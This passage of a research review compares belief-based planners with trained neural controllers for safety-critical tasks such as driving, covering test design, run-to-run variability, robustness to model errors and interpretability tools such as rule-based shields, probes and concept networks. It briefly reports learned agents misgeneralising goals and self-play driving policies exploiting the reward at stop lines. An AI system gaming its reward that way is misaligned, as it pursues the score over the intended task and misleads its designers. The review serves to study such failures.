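The small state spaces also favour planners. The tasks have between 32 and 128 states, so HSVI could find a good policy in about five minutes. The photographs make the observation space enormous, but the planning problem that remains after classification is tiny. The experiments therefore support choosing a classifier with a planner over stock DQN when the dynamics are known, the state space is small and labelled images are available, but they don't support a general conclusion about planning and learning.

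### What a fair test would involve

A fair test would give the planner and the learner the same information. If the planner receives the exact dynamics and labelled images, the learner should have the same labels and a simulator with the same dynamics to train in. The learner should also be recurrent and well tuned. Alternatively, both could start with only recorded experience, so that the planner would have to learn its model and plan with any errors in it.

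The test should also separate perception from decision-making. The experiments of Schäfers and colleagues partly do this by giving HSVI and DQN the same classifier. They mention, but do not test, a learner that receives the planner's full belief as its input. If it did as well as HSVI, HSVI's advantage would come from tracking the belief and not from searching ahead.

Researchers should then make the simulated world differ from the planner's model in known steps, for example by having pedestrians change direction more and more often. Pusse and Klusch's zigzag test gives some indication of what might happen, but it covers only one kind of difference. Both controllers should have the same short time limit for each decision, and researchers should train each learner several times and count the runs that fail.

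Studies of safety-critical control should report accidents as well as average reward, but measuring accident rates takes many episodes. If a controller has no accidents in 1,000 independent episodes, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. A standard test needs around 23,500 episodes per controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1 and 2 in 1,000. The 2019 pedestrian study used nearly that many scenes, while the image experiments used 1,000 episodes or fewer for each result.

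The task should combine camera images with many hidden variables. The driving tests included several road users with unknown intentions but supplied exact or nearly exact positions. In the image tests, which used real photographs, the hidden state was little more than the position of one agent or the colour of one light. At a crowded junction seen through cameras, a classifier would have to produce estimates for dozens of people at once, and a planner would have to search through their possible movements before the car had to act.

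## How predictable each kind of controller is

An average score, however fairly researchers measure it, reveals little about how predictable a controller is. Researchers can measure three kinds of predictability separately:

- **Spread between training runs.** They train several controllers with the same procedure, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random number generator), and compare the average scores.
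- **Spread between episodes.** They keep one finished controller fixed, run it many times, and look at the whole range of outcomes.
- **Sensitivity to small changes.** They alter one feature of a familiar task and measure how much the controller's score or actions change.

A controller can be predictable on one measure and unpredictable on another. The junction car that listens once and crosses only on silence follows a rule that is easy to foresee, yet its undiscounted reward is +1 in 72% of episodes, 0 in 27% and −20 in 1%. The standard deviation is 2.1, about four times the mean of 0.52, and all of this variation comes from the ambulances and the detector. The spread between episodes therefore combines any randomness in the controller with randomness in its environment.

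### Different results from the same training

The seed of a training run determines the network's initial parameters and the random actions it tries, and so the experience it learns from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran a standard algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running, and changed only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. The p-value was 0.0016, and a difference is usually considered statistically significant below 0.05.

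The choice of implementation also had a large effect. Three implementations of TRPO, with networks of the same size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. With another algorithm, PPO, a larger policy network lowered the average score from 2,201 to −1,180. But the spread depends on the task and the algorithm. The 95% confidence interval for PPO's average on HalfCheetah was 1,920 to 4,165, while TRPO's on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was 2,854 to 3,076.

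*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, which is usually too few. If the average performance of two methods differs by one standard deviation across runs, a standard test with five runs of each method will detect the difference only about 29% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 17 runs of each.

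The manufacturer of a safety-critical product can deal with some of this spread during development by training twenty networks, testing them all and installing the best one. However, the best score of twenty is partly luck, so the chosen network needs fresh tests. Every later retraining also produces a new controller, and the old test results don't automatically apply to it.

A planner such as HSVI has an advantage in predictability. Two runs on the same model may return different policies, but each policy's value at the starting belief is within ε of the optimum, so their values in the model differ by at most ε. The planner loses this advantage if it has to learn its model, as the four failed training runs of DualSMC showed.

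### What an average hides

A single trained network can produce very different episodes. *Let's Play Again* (2019), which used Atari games, describes itself as the first study of this variability in individual deep reinforcement learning models. It argues that besides training with several seeds, researchers have to report how each trained network's play varies.

Planners have the same problem. In a grid world from *CAR-DESPOT* (2023), a robot succeeds by reaching a goal and fails by hitting a wall. Over 100 runs of each planner, total rewards mostly fell into two clusters, one for each outcome, so few runs had a total near the average. CAR-DESPOT, a version of DESPOT that reasons about hidden common causes, reached the goal in 53 runs with a learned model and 48 with the correct one. That difference could easily be chance, but even a correct model does not make individual episodes predictable.

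### Small changes to a familiar task

An early demonstration of the third problem used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but often missed the coin and ran to the end. It had never been trained on a level where reaching the coin and reaching the end were different.

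This failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, differs from ordinary poor performance because no number of tests on the original levels would reveal it. The researchers remedied it by placing the coin at random in some training levels, and the more often they did so, the less often the agent ignored the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

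Go programs that beat the best human players can have similar blind spots and lose to opponents that play weakly but unusually. These programs typically combine a trained network with tree search and know the rules exactly, so a perfect model of the game does not prevent such defeats.

A drop in score is hard to interpret if the altered task is also harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making tasks easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Pong, another stops the opponent's paddle from moving while the ball travels towards the agent. That should not make returning the ball any harder, but agents had learned to infer the ball's height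 from the opponent's paddle.

Researchers tested several algorithms, each trained for 200 million frames, on about 30 variations of 17 games. They also recruited around 130 people for a study of 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation of it for another 15. People clearly improved on 13 of the 15 variations. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep learning agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of them.

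The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did worse on them. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the networks stayed fixed. IMPALA's original scores were so high that it still averaged above human expert level on the larger set of variations. Even so, a network's behavior is not usefully predictable if it can master a busy road and then fail on an empty one.

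Newer algorithms had not closed the gap. i-DQN, published in 2025, lost more performance than IMPALA, which dates from 2018. Changing the input helped more than changing the learning rule. SCoBots, which extract objects from the image and then use decision trees, lost about 20% overall and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Agents of this type are largely unaffected by colour changes, but most still did badly when the rules of movement changed.

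### Randomness in a planner's search

Planners that compute a policy in advance give the same action for the same belief every time. Online planners such as POMCP and DESPOT draw random samples before each decision, so they may give different actions for the same belief.

Suppose the junction car believes an ambulance is coming with probability 0.04 and has to choose between crossing now and never crossing. Crossing has an expected reward of 1 − 21 × 0.04 = 0.16, so it is the better choice. A planner that draws 100 states from this belief estimates the value of crossing as 1 − 21n/100, where n is the number of samples with an ambulance. If n is 5 or more, the estimate is negative and the car does not cross. This happens in 37% of decisions with 100 samples, about 11% with 1,000, and almost none with 10,000.

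The designer can fix the random seed to make the planner's choice repeatable, but this does not make the choice easier to predict. Even with a fixed seed, the choice may vary on a real vehicle. Ye and colleagues call DESPOT an "anytime" algorithm, meaning that it keeps improving its plan until time runs out. If another program is using the processor, the planner gets through fewer samples and may choose a different action from the same belief.

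Changing a planner's settings can also have surprising effects. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car that had to make three lane changes within a kilometre. For some of their simpler planners, one increase in the penalty for unsafe situations raised the share of drives that contained such a situation. The likely reason, they suggest, is that the more cautious car stayed on the road longer and so met more events that its inaccurate model did not predict. Hard braking per kilometre still fell as the penalty rose.

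### Planners with the wrong dynamics

Researchers apply the third test to planners by changing the world and leaving the planner's model as it was. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) did this on an 8 × 8 version of FrozenLake in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*. The agent can see where it is, so the only difficulty is the slippery ice, on which it moves in the intended direction with probability 0.4 and otherwise slips sideways. The planner's model was correct everywhere except next to holes, where the probability it assigned to moving as intended was too high.

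| Overstatement next to holes | Ordinary planner | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.249 | not run |
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.177 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.171 |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The figures are average discounted rewards over 1,000 seeds. At the largest error, the model assumed that the agent never slips next to a hole, when in fact it slips 60% of the time. The ordinary planner lost two-thirds of its reward. Its calculations did not reveal the error, because routes next to holes were perfectly safe in the model.

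The robust planner assumes the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of its model. Shazman and colleagues set this distance to the true size of the model's error, which engineers would rarely know. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the robust planner did better when the unmodelled disturbance was large and worse when it was small. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) tried the same method on a 16 × 16 FrozenLake and found no consistent advantage over an ordinary planner.

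Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, report larger gains for robust search. In one task, a gambler tries to reach a target sum, and the ordinary planner tended to stake everything on a single bet when its model overstated the chance of winning. But on their version of FrozenLake, the ordinary planner succeeded in only 10% of runs even with the correct model, compared with 32% to 35% for the two best robust versions. Something other than model error must therefore account for much of the difference between these planners.

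Sunberg and Kochenderfer's lane-change planner did only slightly worse when they gave it wrong assumptions about which driving habits go together, such as preferred speed and following distance. It did much worse when the drivers on the road were more extreme than any in its model, but only a little worse when the model included a wider range of drivers than the road did. They therefore recommend assuming too much variety in other drivers rather than too little.

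### Planners with the wrong sensor model

Sensors drift, get dirty and wear out, so engineers need to know how large an error a policy can tolerate. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate this for a finished policy with finitely many memory states. The method finds the largest δ for which the policy still keeps a required share of its value when every observation probability shifts by up to δ in the most harmful direction. The worst-case value never rises as δ grows, so the method can home in on the largest tolerable δ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

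The junction shows how this works. Without discounting, crossing after one silence is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52. In the worst case, the detector is silent less often on a clear road and more often when there is an ambulance:

0.9 × (0.8 − δ) − 20 × 0.1 × (0.1 + δ) = 0.52 − 2.9δ

The plan loses a quarter of its value when 2.9δ = 0.13, so δ is about 0.045. Kraske and colleagues' results for standard test problems vary far more widely:

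| Problem | δ for a 5% loss | δ for a 25% loss | δ for an 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| Baby (when to feed a crying baby) | 0.027 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 0.14 | 0.71 | impossible |

In Tiger, an error of one and a half percentage points in the sensor model can reduce the value by a quarter, because opening one wrong door cancels out the reward from many right ones. In RockSample, even a completely wrong sensor model reduces the value by no more than 35%, because the rover gets much of its reward without relying on the sensor. An engineer could not predict this difference from the algorithm, which was the same for both policies.

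Kraske and colleagues also compared two handwritten policies for checking factory parts, one written for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with about 90%. Both let through roughly one faulty part in a hundred, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerated much more additional error. A better sensor may therefore make a system less predictable if the designer relies on its accuracy and removes double checks.

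The planner can also learn its model as it acts. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) extends POMCP to do this by treating the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state. If the junction car assigns equal probability to its detector catching nine ambulances in ten and six in ten, its belief in an ambulance after one silent reading is 0.034, between the 0.014 and 0.053 that the two models give separately. The car would learn slowly which detector it has, because the first sounds an alarm in 27% of readings and the second in 24%. Like robust planning, this helps only if the true model is among the possibilities considered.

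### Smaller errors or traceable errors

These experiments do not show that planners make smaller errors than trained networks when the world changes. The planner on the ice lost two-thirds of its reward because of a mistake about a few squares. IMPALA's losses on the Atari variations were often similar in size, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

When a planner with an explicit model fails, engineers can look for the cause in the model. Shazman and colleagues' planner failed because of one number, the assumed chance of slipping next to a hole. Engineers could measure that number on real ice, correct it and plan again without changing anything else. They can also check a model before anyone is hurt, using a method like Kraske and colleagues' to find out which numbers have to be accurate. By contrast, researchers discovered the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's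 paddle only when they changed the game, and no single network parameter was responsible for it.

Tracing an error is not always easy, because a model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to which errors matter. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to one decision-relevant variable in a planner's model. In 240 episodes, the agent reached its goal 197 times, ran out of time 8 times and walked into a hazard 35 times. The model's total prediction error did not predict which episodes would fail. Conversely, in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), one learned model of a pendulum had about eight times the squared prediction error of another, but planning with either gave statistically indistinguishable results.

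The advantage also depends on people being able to read the model's assumptions. If the observation model is a neural network, as in *VOiLA*, engineers may trace an accident to that network but still not know why its output was wrong. The classifier that gave wrong answers with high confidence on noisy images of traffic lights is an example. And if the model leaves something out, such as an ambulance without a siren, engineers have no number to correct until someone thinks of it.

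### Robustness from varied training

Supporters of learning reasonably reply that people who write models cannot foresee everything that happens on a road, while a simulator can expose a policy to far more situations than those people could describe. In Pusse and Klusch's test, the learned policy handled a zigzagging pedestrian better than the planner did, which supports this argument.

Designers commonly use two methods to add variety. Domain randomisation changes features of the simulated world, such as friction or the behaviour of other vehicles, between episodes. In self-play, copies of the policy drive among each other, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. Gigaflow combines the two methods. *TerraZero* (2026) describes it as the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving, and says its policies are robust to situations unlike those in training. But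 Gigaflow used only synthetic maps, and all its vehicles had the same dynamics.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends this approach to camera images and reports that performance improved in proportion to the amount of training experience. To save computation, it used a form of DAgger, in which a learner acts for itself and a teacher supplies the right action for the situations the learner gets into. After the part that processes images was lightly adapted, the policies also drove robustly from real-world observations. This is the best evidence here that robustness learned in simulation can carry over to real sensor data.

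Self-play also introduces its own assumptions. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without recordings of human drivers. In specially constructed scenarios, the policies got through junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. They performed worse than Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks, probably in part because they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

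Relying on cooperation makes sense for a car trained only with copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that policies trained to maximise reward in self-play "may behave unpredictably" and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for driving like a human, using a separate model that predicts human driving.

A learned policy also depends on assumptions about the world, but they are in its simulator and reward. Researchers can trace some failures back to them, as the Tartu team did, which weakens the claim that only a planner's errors are traceable. Spreading the coins over the end of a level and giving a planner a wider range of drivers are similar remedies, since both prepare a controller for more variety than its designer expects. The planner's engineers can usually test a corrected assumption by planning again, whereas the Tartu team would have to retrain its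 policy and check that the new one has not developed a different fault.

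## What people can read from a planner and from a neural policy

Engineers can often trace a planner's errors because it computes with quantities that have names. For each decision, it can log:

- the belief;
- the estimated value of each action;
- the model behind these numbers, including the transition probabilities, the observation model and the rewards;
- the search tree, with the futures the planner examined and how often it tried each action.

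Developers can also log every number inside a neural network, but those numbers have no labels.

### Diagnosing a bad crossing

Suppose the junction car may take one reading and must then cross or stay put. It crosses, and an ambulance drives into its path. The table lists four possible faults.

| Fault | Log of the decision | Check that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | Alarm; belief 0; value of crossing +1 | Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.33 after an alarm |
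| Too little search | Alarm; belief 0.33; value of crossing +1 from five simulations | With 10,000 simulations, the value is about −6 |
| Wrong model | Silence; belief 0.014; value of crossing +0.71 | In tests, the detector catches six ambulances in ten, not nine |
| Wrong reward | Silence; belief 0.014; value of crossing +0.71 | The detector works as modelled, but a 1.4% risk is unacceptable |

A wrong belief is the easiest fault to find, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. The belief may be wrong because the planner represents it with only 20 sampled states. If the planner draws them from the starting belief of 0.1, there is a 12% chance that none contains an ambulance. In that case, reweighting the samples can never raise the belief above zero, however many alarms follow.

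If the planner runs too few simulations, the log can contain a correct belief next to a value that is inconsistent with it. With a belief of 0.33, five simulated crossings will all be clear about 13% of the time, and the planner then values crossing at +1. The search tree records the number of simulations, so the engineer can see that the estimate came from only five and run a longer search.

A wrong model and a wrong reward leave identical logs, so engineers need evidence from outside the planner to tell them apart. For example, they could drive a vehicle with its siren on past a parked test car a hundred times and count how often the detector fires. A count near 60 would mean the model is wrong. If the count is near 90, the model is right and the car did what its rewards called for, so the designer has to change the penalty or add a limit on risk.

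### Fitting rules to a planner's decisions

The junction log is short because the problem has one hidden fact and two actions. A DESPOT tree can hold more than a million beliefs, and each belief may cover the intentions of many pedestrians. Nobody can read a whole tree of that size, and each tree explains only one decision.

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) argue in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* that POMCP plans only for the belief it has reached, so engineers have no written policy to inspect beforehand. They call such policies "intrinsically hard to interpret and test". POMCP's behaviour as a whole is hard to understand even though all its beliefs and values are available, which qualifies the usual claim that planners are interpretable.

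XPOMCP summarises a planner's behaviour by fitting rules to a record of its past beliefs and actions. An expert writes a rule template with an unknown value, such as "cross if and only if the belief in an ambulance is at most x". A solver then finds the value of x that makes the rule match as many recorded decisions as possible. The expert can add hard conditions, such as an upper limit on x, which the solver must meet even if the rule matches fewer decisions.

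Suppose the junction car always crossed at beliefs of 0.014 or less and waited at 0.10 or more, except that it once crossed at 0.33. Any threshold x from 0.014 up to just below 0.10 explains every decision except the crossing at 0.33. The solver selects a value close to the recorded beliefs, such as 0.014.

Some exceptions are only near misses, because a simple rule can't match a complicated policy exactly. XPOMCP therefore measures how far the belief P behind each exception lies from the nearest belief Q that satisfies the rule, using the Hellinger distance:

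H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible state. The crossing at 0.33 has a distance of 0.35 from the rule. Mazzi and colleagues often use 0.1 as the limit, so XPOMCP would flag this crossing as unexpected.

In one test by Mazzi and colleagues, a simulated robot drives along a path of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and the robot has only a noisy sensor to judge which. Driving fast earns more reward but carries a collision risk of 2.8%, 11% or 25%, depending on how obstructed the segment is. Mazzi and colleagues deliberately set c, the constant that scales POMCP's bonus for rarely tried actions, slightly too low. The solver produced a rule to drive fast if and only if the probability of a clear segment is at least 0.910 or the probability of a heavily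 obstructed one is at most 0.011.

Of 3,500 decisions, 33 did not match the rule, and XPOMCP flagged four of them. In the worst one, the robot drove fast when the three conditions were almost equally likely, at a collision risk of about 13%. Someone reading 3,500 log entries could easily have missed that decision.

People can also check a readable rule for mistakes, and this one allows a higher collision risk than intended. Mazzi and colleagues required a risk below 5% and calculated a worst case of 3.3%, but they calculated it for a belief with both probabilities exactly at their limits. Because the rule joins the two limits with "or", meeting one is enough. A robot that gives a segment a 99% probability of being lightly obstructed and a 1% probability of being heavily obstructed is therefore allowed to drive fast, at a risk of about 11%. The noisy sensor may seldom lead to such a belief.

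### Rules as a shield

XPOMCP can also turn its rules into a shield that blocks unsafe actions during operation. Before each search, the shield removes the actions that the rules forbid in the current belief, and POMCP chooses among the rest. If no action is left, the robot takes a safe default action that the designer specified.

Mazzi and colleagues tested shields on four tasks, including one in which a robot must recharge before its battery runs out. They weakened POMCP by setting c too low or by allowing few simulations, fitted the rules to the weakened planner's decisions, and then reran that planner with the shield.

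| Task and POMCP setting | Reward without shield | Reward with shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, correct c | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Tiger, c far too low | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
| Speed control, correct c | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| Speed control, c slightly too low | 18.0 | 22.7 | 12 |
| Speed control, c far too low | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |
| Battery, correct c | 46.8 | 48.8 | 6 |
| Battery, c far too low | 30.3 | 42.5 | 155 |
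| RockSample, 2,048 simulations | 8.8 | 10.3 | 237 |

On Tiger, the shield restored the optimal reward even though about a quarter of the decisions behind its rules were wrong. This was possible because the template already required a confidence above 0.9 before opening a door. On speed control, the shield improved the reward even with the correct c, by blocking a few fast moves that POMCP had chosen after too little simulation. With c far too low, the gain was not statistically significant. The shield restricted only fast driving, and POMCP also chose poorly between the two lower speeds.

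These rewards do not show how much safer the robots became. Without a shield, 31 of 100 speed-control runs failed at the worst setting, but Mazzi and colleagues do not report how many failed with one. The shield also allows any action taken at a belief within the Hellinger limit of the rule. At the junction, a limit of 0.1 around a threshold of 0.014 would allow the car to cross at beliefs up to about 0.066, and crossing at that upper belief has a negative expected reward.

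The shield calculates risk from the planner's belief and model, so it can catch errors in the search but not in the sensor model. With the weaker siren detector, it would underestimate the risk after silence, just as the planner does. Experts also have to know what form a sensible rule would take. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is prone to the experts' biases and does not work if nobody knows the structure of the problem beforehand.

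### Tests with people

An engineer may be able to interpret a log that a passenger or a soldier cannot. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues write in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017) that POMDP-based robots may behave optimally, but their behaviour is often "impenetrable to human teammates". People may then rely on a robot when they should not, or ignore it when it is right.

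*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) presents sentence templates for each part of a POMDP. A program fills them in with numbers from the robot's model. One template expresses the belief as a percentage confidence, another lists the sensor readings, and a third states how often a sensor fails to detect a threat. Others give the chance of injury and the expected effects of an action on the person's safety and the time taken.

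They then recruited 220 people online for simulated missions in which a person and a robot search eight buildings. The robot scans each building and declares it safe or dangerous. The person decides whether to put on protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without the gear is fatal, and the team has to start again.

The robot was always right in half of the experimental conditions, while in the other half it had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, leading the robot to report that the building was safe. Some participants received only the robot's assessment, and others also received a confidence level or the readings from two or three sensors.

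Explanations improved people's understanding of the robot, their trust in it and the team's performance. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports the same overall result with 160 participants. The two papers use the same scenario and overlapping conditions, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

Sensor readings can help people trace a robot's mistake to a faulty sensor. If the robot reports that its camera detected no gunmen and calls a building safe, someone who then finds gunmen there can work out that the camera is unreliable. A confidence level takes less thought to interpret, but Wang and colleagues explain that it falls only when the other sensors contradict the camera. If the other sensors happen to agree with a wrong camera reading, the robot reports high confidence in a wrong conclusion.

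Team performance is better evidence than trust ratings, because someone who trusts the faulty robot more will enter dangerous buildings without protection more often. The task was much simpler than driving, since the robot gave advice about one building at a time and participants could read a sentence before acting. The studies support showing people the robot's beliefs and sensor readings, but they did not test whether anyone could follow a plan over many steps.

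### Saliency maps

A planner's belief is part of the computation that chooses the action. An engineer can confirm this by changing the belief from 0.014 to 0.33 and running the search again with the same random seed. With enough simulations, the planner's choice changes from crossing to waiting.

Explanations of neural policies often come from a separate method applied afterwards. Such an explanation may sound reasonable without being faithful, that is, without describing what actually produced the action.

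Saliency maps, a common example, colour each part of an image according to how strongly it affects the network's output. Some methods calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output, and others blur one patch at a time and run the network again. If a car stops and the map highlights the area around a pedestrian, the map shows only that this region of the image strongly affected the output. It does not establish that the network recognised a person there, or that it would stop for the same person on the other side of the road.

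In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They then turned some of these explanations into predictions and tested them by changing the games. In Breakout, where a player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, saliency maps that highlighted the area around a gap had suggested that agents learn to aim for gaps. If so, the same pattern should appear around the gap when the wall is mirrored, but it did not appear consistently. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot establish them.

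Changing the environment is a stronger test than inspecting the map because it measures what the agent does. Blüml and colleagues also used this method to find that Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle. It requires a simulator that can alter one feature at a time, and the tester must already suspect the right feature.

### Decision trees

Developers can replace a network with a policy that people can read, instead of explaining the network. One such policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives the example of a grid with four squares and a goal at the bottom right. A tree with one test is enough to reach the goal. If the agent is in the left column, it moves right, and otherwise it moves down.

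Most methods first train a neural network and then train a tree to imitate it. In VIPER, a prominent example, the tree chooses the actions during training, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation that follows. However, the tree that best imitates the network may not be the best tree for the task. If a network waits only when a siren sounds, which happens in one step out of a hundred, a tree that always crosses agrees with it 99% of the time. VIPER reduces this problem by giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

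If the finished tree controls the car, people who read it are reading the actual computation, and it no longer matters whether the tree agrees with the network. If the network still controls the car and the tree only explains it, the explanation is wrong whenever the two disagree. Developers then need to measure how often the tree matches the network in rare and dangerous situations as well as on average.

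Training a tree directly on rewards would avoid imitation, but Kohler and colleagues found that reinforcement learning does this poorly. They studied a method that treats each test in the tree as an extra action with its own small reward or penalty. In the four-square grid, the learner starts each decision with no information about which square it is in. It can test whether it is in the left column, then either test again or move. Each move erases the test results.

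The learner must not have access to its exact position, because otherwise it would not need to make queries and would not produce a tree. This makes the task a POMDP, even though the original grid is fully visible. After a query shows that it is in the left column, the learner can't distinguish the upper square from the lower one, so its value estimates mix the two. It also has no memory of earlier moves that could distinguish them. Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

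Kohler and colleagues tested standard algorithms, and others adapted to hidden states, on very simple tasks with known optimal trees. The algorithms consistently failed to learn those trees but succeeded when learning a tree did not involve hidden information. The direct method also had limitations compared with VIPER on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task.

Even a small tree is readable only if people can understand what it tests. A test of whether an ambulance is within 50 metres is easy to understand, but a test of the brightness of pixel 4,812 is not. The tree-based Atari agents mentioned earlier avoided testing pixels by first extracting objects from the image, but errors in that extraction do not appear in the tree.

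### Readable memory

A tree that considers only the current input cannot combine several siren readings. To allow this, Nishimori and colleagues gave a neural policy a small set of separate memory states instead of the continuous numbers a recurrent network uses. At each step, the policy uses the previous memory state and observation to choose the current memory state, then chooses an action. After training, they ran the policy 10,000 times and drew a graph of every combination of observation and memory state that occurred, with the action for each. A program can check such finite-state controllers exactly (see the section on proofs).

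In one task, the agent learns at the start whether a reward lies to the left or the right and has to remember this until it reaches a fork. The graph showed that the agent used its two memory states to store the direction. It also showed that the agent wasted one step before setting off when the reward was on the right.

According to the graph for Tiger, the agent opens the opposite door after hearing the tiger at least twice in a row on the same side. Two matching sounds give a belief of 0.97, so this resembles the rule that Mazzi and colleagues fitted to POMCP, which opens a door when the belief is at least 0.966. But if the sounds are left, right, right, the belief in "right" is only 0.85. An agent that followed the learned rule literally would still open a door, although the belief is below the POMCP threshold. Under the rewards Nishimori and colleagues used, opening a door at 0.85 has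 an expected reward of −0.065, while listening again has a reward of −0.01. An engineer could find this possible fault from the graph before the agent makes the mistake.

The approach works only if a few memory states are enough, and Nishimori and colleagues limit their claim to relatively simple tasks. Their agent for the Tiger problem had ten memory states. The graph of an agent that also tracked 20 pedestrians would be as hard to read as a large search tree.

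### Beliefs and plans inside a network

Researchers can also look for readable information in a network not designed to be readable. They usually train a probe, a small second model that predicts something meaningful from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Lambrechts and colleagues found that recurrent networks come to encode task-relevant beliefs, which makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the networks act on something like a belief. To test this, researchers would need to alter the encoded belief and check whether the action changes accordingly.

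Bush, Chung and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025 on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network had learned from rewards alone, without a planner or a model of the game. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan several moves long, which the network refined over successive computation steps.

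The researchers then altered the network's internal numbers to encode a different route, and the network tended to follow it. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the plan affected behaviour in the predicted way. It also means that a policy may be able to plan even without a built-in search. However, Sokoban has no hidden state, and the researchers knew which features of a plan to look for, whereas an engineer investigating a crash may not.

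A sparse autoencoder reduces the need to guess what a neural network represents. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal numbers as combinations of a few active features from a large set. Researchers then examine which images activate each feature and try to name it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies this method to a small driving network that uses one front camera. The features identified the car's intended route with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was trained without route labels.

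The paper also compares the effects of editing objects in the camera image with those of changing the features directly. The two tended to agree only moderately. Some features that responded clearly to visible objects had no clear effect on braking, so knowing what such a feature responds to does not explain why the car braked. The tests used recorded scenes, in which the car's actions could not affect the next image, so they do not establish how changing a feature would affect a whole drive.

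### Concepts in a self-driving car

The self-driving company Motional and researchers at MIT developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a method that makes an explanation part of a driving network's computation. They published it in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a module, inserted in the middle of the network, that converts internal numbers into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final part of the network uses these concepts to choose a path, and a display shows them to the person in the car. The module learned the concepts from 130 million labelled driving scenes.

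*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) contrasts CW-Net's concepts with ordinary-language explanations that a system generates after it has acted, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate. CW-Net's final decision depends only on the concepts, so they are what Tomov, a senior member of the team, calls "causally faithful". Engineers can test this by switching off one concept while leaving the rest of the input unchanged. If the car stopped because of "approaching stopped vehicle", it should then drive on.

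That test has a possible loophole. If a concept is a score between 0 and 1, small differences in the score can carry information that the concept's name does not suggest. The final part of the network might learn, for example, that "close to cyclist" tends to be slightly higher in rain. To check for this, engineers could round the scores to yes or no and see whether the car still drives the same way.

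A concept can correctly explain a network's decision and still describe the road wrongly, much as a planner's log may contain a wrong belief. During tests, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. According to Tomov, CW-Net's display showed that the driving network was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

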